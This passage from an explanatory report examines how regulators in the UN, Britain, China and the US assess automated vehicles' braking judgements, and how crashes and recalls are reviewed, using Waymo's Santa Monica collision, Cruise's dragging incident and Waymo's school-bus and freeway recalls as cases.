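The official guidance for Regulation 185 isn't final. Experts settled nearly 60 proposed changes in July, and according to GlobalAutoRegs, the plan was to send the text to the UN forum in November 2026 for adoption in March 2027. The regulation could therefore take effect about two months before the guidance is adopted.

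The requirement for an explanation is modest, but it gives an assessor something to evaluate. The guidance doesn't define what counts as a bad explanation.

### Britain, China and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles and use it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. Those aims correspond to the attentive-driver standard for individual vehicles and the average-driver standard for a fleet, so a manufacturer can't rely on a good overall record alone. In 2025 the government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

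China's national rules are due to take effect in July 2027. The Chinese representative said at the UN in January 2026 that the rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions, according to the session reports on GlobalAutoRegs. More detail could give an assessor firmer grounds for rejecting a braking choice, but someone has to pick the values and defend them.

The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the general federal standards. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance one chapter at a time and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. The proposed chapters include safety cases, testing methods, and "behavioral competencies" (things the vehicle must be able to do, such as respond to a car that cuts in). The chapter on competencies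 could lead to common tests, but manufacturers could ignore them as long as the guidance stays voluntary.

| Rules | Who examines the system before release | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | The authority that grants approval | Due to take effect about 30 January 2027 |
| GTR 26 | An assessor chosen under national rules | Established, but each country must adopt it |
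| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | The government | Law since 2024, full system planned for 2027 |
| China's national rules | Chinese authorities | Due to take effect in July 2027 |
| US federal guidance | The manufacturer itself | Voluntary, open for comment until July 2027 |

### Who can question a braking choice

To question a braking choice, an assessor needs the skill to see that it matters and access to the evidence behind it. Regulation 185 addresses skill by setting competence requirements for approval authorities. According to the session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked whether these also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad, and the UK's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it. This makes sense if receiving authorities don't repeat the assessment. But if the granting authority accepts a jerk limit that is too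 strict for emergencies, cars with that limit can go on sale in other countries without another expert examining it.

Authorities could find it harder to get information about a driving system if suppliers can have it approved separately from the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a British paper from October 2026, separate approval would avoid repeating the same assessment for every model, but companies might withhold information and legal responsibility could become unclear. A carmaker that bought such a system might not know why it waits before braking, and the authority approving the car might have to ask the supplier, which would not be the applicant.

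Learned policies make both problems worse. In October 2026, Japan told the UN group that systems trained end to end offer limited insight into their decisions, and that their behaviour can be hard to reproduce and their crashes hard to explain. Japan proposed examining whether these systems need their own requirements. The group's next phase of work runs into 2029, so manufacturers may well seek approval for such systems before the group has decided.

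The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI through the manufacturer's procedures for data, training, testing and changes, which would avoid special AI tests or a new approval for each model update. Developers could then fix faults quickly. But a company could follow every procedure and still change how its cars brake, so the authority should at least see how each new version performs on the developer's fixed set of emergency tests.

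Britain's Act gives the government some leverage to get information from companies, because it makes it an offence to withhold safety-relevant information or give false information. In the United States, federal officials usually question companies after something has gone wrong. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes and seeks to extend that requirement, with changes, in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A crash report can show that a car braked late, but not that the developer chose a one-second delay, unless someone at the regulator knows to ask.

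Assessing a learned policy requires running it as well as reading about it. An authority could run its own emergency scenarios on the developer's simulator. It could move a pedestrian half a metre, lower the road friction or start the car 10 km/h faster, and check whether the braking changes sensibly. The authority would need engineers who know what sensible braking looks like, and a developer willing to let them use the simulator.

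## Reviewing the controller's judgement after a crash

A crash can reveal an emergency that assessors did not think to test before the car's release. Investigators may also have a much better record than a human driver's memory, because an automated driving system can log what it detected, what it predicted other people would do and what it planned, as well as how the car moved.

### Reconstructing the decision

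A reviewer first has to establish whether the person or the software was controlling the car. In June 2026 a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that federal investigators found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor.

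If the software was in control, the reviewer can go on as follows:

1. Build a timeline: when the hazard came into view, when the software detected it, when it predicted a conflict, when it called for braking and when the car began to slow. At 17 mph (27 km/h), each tenth of a second between entries costs 0.76 m of road.
2. Replay the recorded sensor data through the software version that was driving, and check that it makes the same decision again.
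3. Change one thing, such as the response time or the approach speed, and see whether the crash still happens.
4. Put a reference driver in the car's place and compare the outcomes.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar review that Waymo does when a test operator takes over from the software. Waymo simulates what the car would have done by itself and checks whether its path overlaps anyone else's recorded path. An overlap doesn't always mean the car would have crashed, because recorded road users can't react to the simulated car. Waymo therefore replaces the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how people avoid collisions.

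Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts in about 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, 29 of which happened only in these simulations. They call the simulated results "informative, but not definitive". Their models gave only one response to each situation, but people's responses vary, so a reviewer should try a range of responses before concluding that a person would have crashed.

Schwall and colleagues replayed each event with the software version that was driving at the time, because newer versions had benefited from lessons learned from those events. Crash reviewers can use the old version to help explain the failure and the new one to test the repair.

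### Perception, prediction or judgement

A reviewer can find the faulty stage by correcting one stage at a time and rerunning the replay after each correction. If the car avoids the crash once it has the right list of objects, perception was at fault. If it avoids the crash only after the forecast of where those objects would go is also corrected, prediction was at fault. If it still brakes too late with both corrected, the braking judgement was at fault, unless no braking could have prevented the crash.

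It is fairer to correct the software's forecast with the range of paths a careful driver would have allowed for than with the exact path the person took. Nobody could have known that path in advance, so using it would make almost any controller look negligent.

This method is harder to apply to a network trained end to end, which may have no separate list of objects to correct. The reviewer can change the scene instead, for example by making a hidden pedestrian visible half a second earlier.

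After a Waymo vehicle hit a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, NHTSA asked Waymo for much of the material needed to review the controller's judgement. It requested video from 30 seconds before contact, shown alongside the car's planned paths, its predictions for other road users, and its speed and acceleration. It also requested a brief explanation of the decision. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

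### A quarter of a second in Santa Monica

The crash happened at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, during drop-off at an elementary school. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the empty Waymo vehicle had just left a passenger at the school and turned into a side street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo braked from 17 mph and hit her near its right headlight. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

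Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its car detected a pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. It says its peer-reviewed model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Waymo doesn't give the response times or the braking behind these figures, but a simple calculation shows roughly what they mean. Assume that the car and the modelled human both brake at a constant 8 m/s², and take the impact speeds as exactly 6 and 14 mph. Slowing from *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>2</sub> takes a distance of

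$$d = \frac{v_1^2 - v_2^2}{2b}$$

Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 m, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 m. The car therefore began braking about 2 m earlier than the modelled human, or about a quarter of a second at 17 mph. If the modelled human braked less hard than the car, the difference in timing was smaller.

That quarter of a second mattered because an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. Waymo therefore has good reason to say that its car's quick response reduced the harm.

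### The speed that the comparison leaves alone

Both figures start from 17 mph. If the car took 0.3 s to respond, a value chosen only for illustration, it would have travelled 2.28 m before braking and 3.16 m while braking, so the girl would have come into view 5.44 m ahead. The modelled human would then have taken about 0.56 s to respond.

The table uses the same response times and distance and changes only the approach speed. It also assumes that the girl stays in the car's path.

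| Approach speed | Car, 0.3 s response | Attentive human, 0.56 s response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 mph | Stops 2.0 m short | Stops 0.6 m short |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.6 m short | Hits her at 10 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 20 mph | Hits her at 13 mph | Hits her at 19 mph |
| 25 mph | Hits her at 21 mph | Hits her at 25 mph |

A human driver at 12 mph would have stopped in time despite responding a quarter of a second later than the car. This also holds if we assume braking of 6 or 10 m/s² instead of 8. In reality, a slower car would probably have had even more margin. The girl came from the left and had nearly crossed in front of the car, so she might have been clear of it if it had arrived slightly later.

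The bottom row supports Waymo. The speed limit was 25 mph, and an attentive driver at that speed would have hit her before the brakes came on. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies autonomous vehicles, points out that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many drivers in school zones. He says a faster car would have done much more harm.

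Whether an attentive human would have done better depends on how fast that human would have been driving. Waymo's model can't be used to estimate that speed if it gives the human the same speed as the car, as the phrase "in this same situation" suggests. It would help to have recordings of careful drivers passing the same school at drop-off time, including the many trips on which nothing happened.

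### What the investigators have found so far

The NTSB's account was still preliminary in September 2026 and gave no probable cause. It places the crash about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a stretch with a 15 mph limit. On the assumptions above, the car was about 7 m past the end of that stretch when the girl came into view. A car accelerating gently, at just under 1 m/s², would go from 15 to 17 mph in that distance. The car in the crash may therefore have obeyed both limits, though the NTSB hasn't published its speed in the 15 mph stretch.

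The car may have needed to do more than obey the speed limit. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a separate investigation into whether it exercised "appropriate caution" given the time, the school and the children nearby. The agency also plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones.

NHTSA said in its opening notice that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB, citing video, described a queue at a stop sign. The difference probably doesn't matter much to the judgement about speed, because in either case a careful driver would have realised that children might be getting out.

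The critics' best argument is that Waymo published a favourable comparison without the data needed to check it. Even if reviewers approved the model in general, that doesn't show whether Waymo applied it correctly to this crash. Riggs also criticises the company's recent record on transparency, although he was referring to a power cut in San Francisco that left many Waymo cars blocking streets.

### The decision after the impact

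An emergency can continue after the car hits someone. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her before stopping. It then pulled over with her beneath it, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

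Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent, and published their reports in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over out of traffic. A camera on the car's left side captured the woman's legs, but the software didn't correctly identify and track her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had hit the car and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

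The error began in perception, but the rule for what to do next also failed. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape between two cars, but when someone might be under the car, the choice resembles braking for an uncertain hazard. If dragging a person is 10,000 times worse than blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay put when the chance that someone is beneath it exceeds about 0.01%. The chance is far higher than that when the car has just had an impact and lost track of a nearby pedestrian, even if its cameras show nobody.

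A reference driver that models only the response before an impact can't be used to assess this second decision. The controller's judgement in the seconds before the crash is also in question. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who worked on UL 4600, has argued that automated vehicles need to recognise and respond to nearby accidents, as a careful driver would after seeing someone hit in the next lane.

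Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change how they behaved after a collision. By then California had suspended its permits, and officials said the company hadn't told them that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian after a crash. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had relied on a video to show the dragging and hadn't pointed it out, and that connection problems had probably interfered with the playback. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. A reviewer who received only the first part of the record would have judged the braking without knowing that the controller then moved the car.

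In Santa Monica, the Waymo car stopped almost at once after the impact. A remote worker called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. But NHTSA is also investigating Waymo's response after that impact.

### From a finding to a recall

Robotaxis rarely go to a garage for a software recall, because the developer usually owns the cars and updates them itself, sometimes before it announces the recall. The recall adds a public account of the fault, the dates and the correction.

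Waymo's school-bus recall involved a driving judgement that went wrong after an apparently unrelated change. American drivers generally have to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo also wanted its cars not to obstruct buses. The company explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that these two aims came into conflict after it changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions. A car would stop for a school bus, wrongly conclude that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to get out of its way.

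| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deployed the changed software widely |
| 22 September | First known incident |
| October | Engineers identified the fault |
| 30 October | A safety committee decided on an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updated the cars |
| 2 December | Its safety board decided on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

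NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo in October after a single incident. It reasoned that others were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. In November, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had a fix and whether it planned to file a recall.

The construction-zone recall involved a different conflict of priorities. In April 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway works six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had changed how it handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active works. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the works, or both. Waymo doesn't say how many incidents came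 from each cause, so it is unclear whether the main fault was in perception or judgement.

The remedy was for the cars to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority over other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, began the update on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

A developer can also correct for a poor judgement by keeping the car out of situations where it might recur. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but wrongly carried on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo's interim remedy, which was to stop driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA told Waymo to amend the filing to describe the final remedy.

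### Checking that the repair worked

Waymo believed its school-bus update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, but Austin's school district reported five more incidents that November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the fix.

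The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, even though most came after it, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following nine months of school. The monthly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA has kept the totals confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, but few school buses run in the summer.

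Later incidents may also have another cause, mistakes by remote workers. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one such incident in Austin in January 2026. The car stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", although the stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Better prediction software wouldn't have corrected that answer. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so a standard based on the average driver would have been too lenient.

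The freeway remedy evidently wasn't enough. In November 2026 Waymo announced another recall over cars entering closed freeway lanes, after California had barred it from the state's freeways, as Chen (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 such entries and says Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways until it had a final fix. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company also filed a second recall that day, for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

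### Checking that it didn't worsen something else

Each repair can create the opposite error. A car that stays stopped for every school bus might block an ambulance. A car that slows whenever it might be near roadworks could drop from 65 to 45 mph because of a few cones on the shoulder, with traffic behind it closing at 20 mph.

The school-bus fault was itself a side effect of an update, and a test that counted only collisions could have missed it because no collisions occurred. A developer therefore needs several kinds of check:

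1. Replay the original incidents with the old and new software. If the old version doesn't repeat the mistake, the new version's success proves little.
2. Vary the scene, and include cases where the opposite action is right, such as an ambulance waiting behind the stopped car.
3. Run the full set of emergency scenarios again, and compare stopping margins and unneeded braking as well as collisions.
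4. Update part of the fleet first, and compare it with the rest in the same places over the same weeks.
5. Count encounters as well as incidents. If the old software failed at one bus in 1,000, it would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure to be reasonably confident that the new software does better.

Waymo updated its cars in stages over 12 days in November 2025, which could have allowed the comparison in step 4. But the release contained other changes to how the cars behaved around school buses, which would have made the result less clear, as in Uber's replay of the Tempe crash. Waymo says in the recall report that validation was successful, but it doesn't describe the tests or their results.

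Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA wants to set binding requirements for how automated vehicles behave, with tests to measure compliance, before President Trump's term ends. If it does, an independent laboratory could run the same test before and after an update. A test of how a car behaves around school buses would need to include situations in which the car should move, because otherwise a car that never moved could pass.
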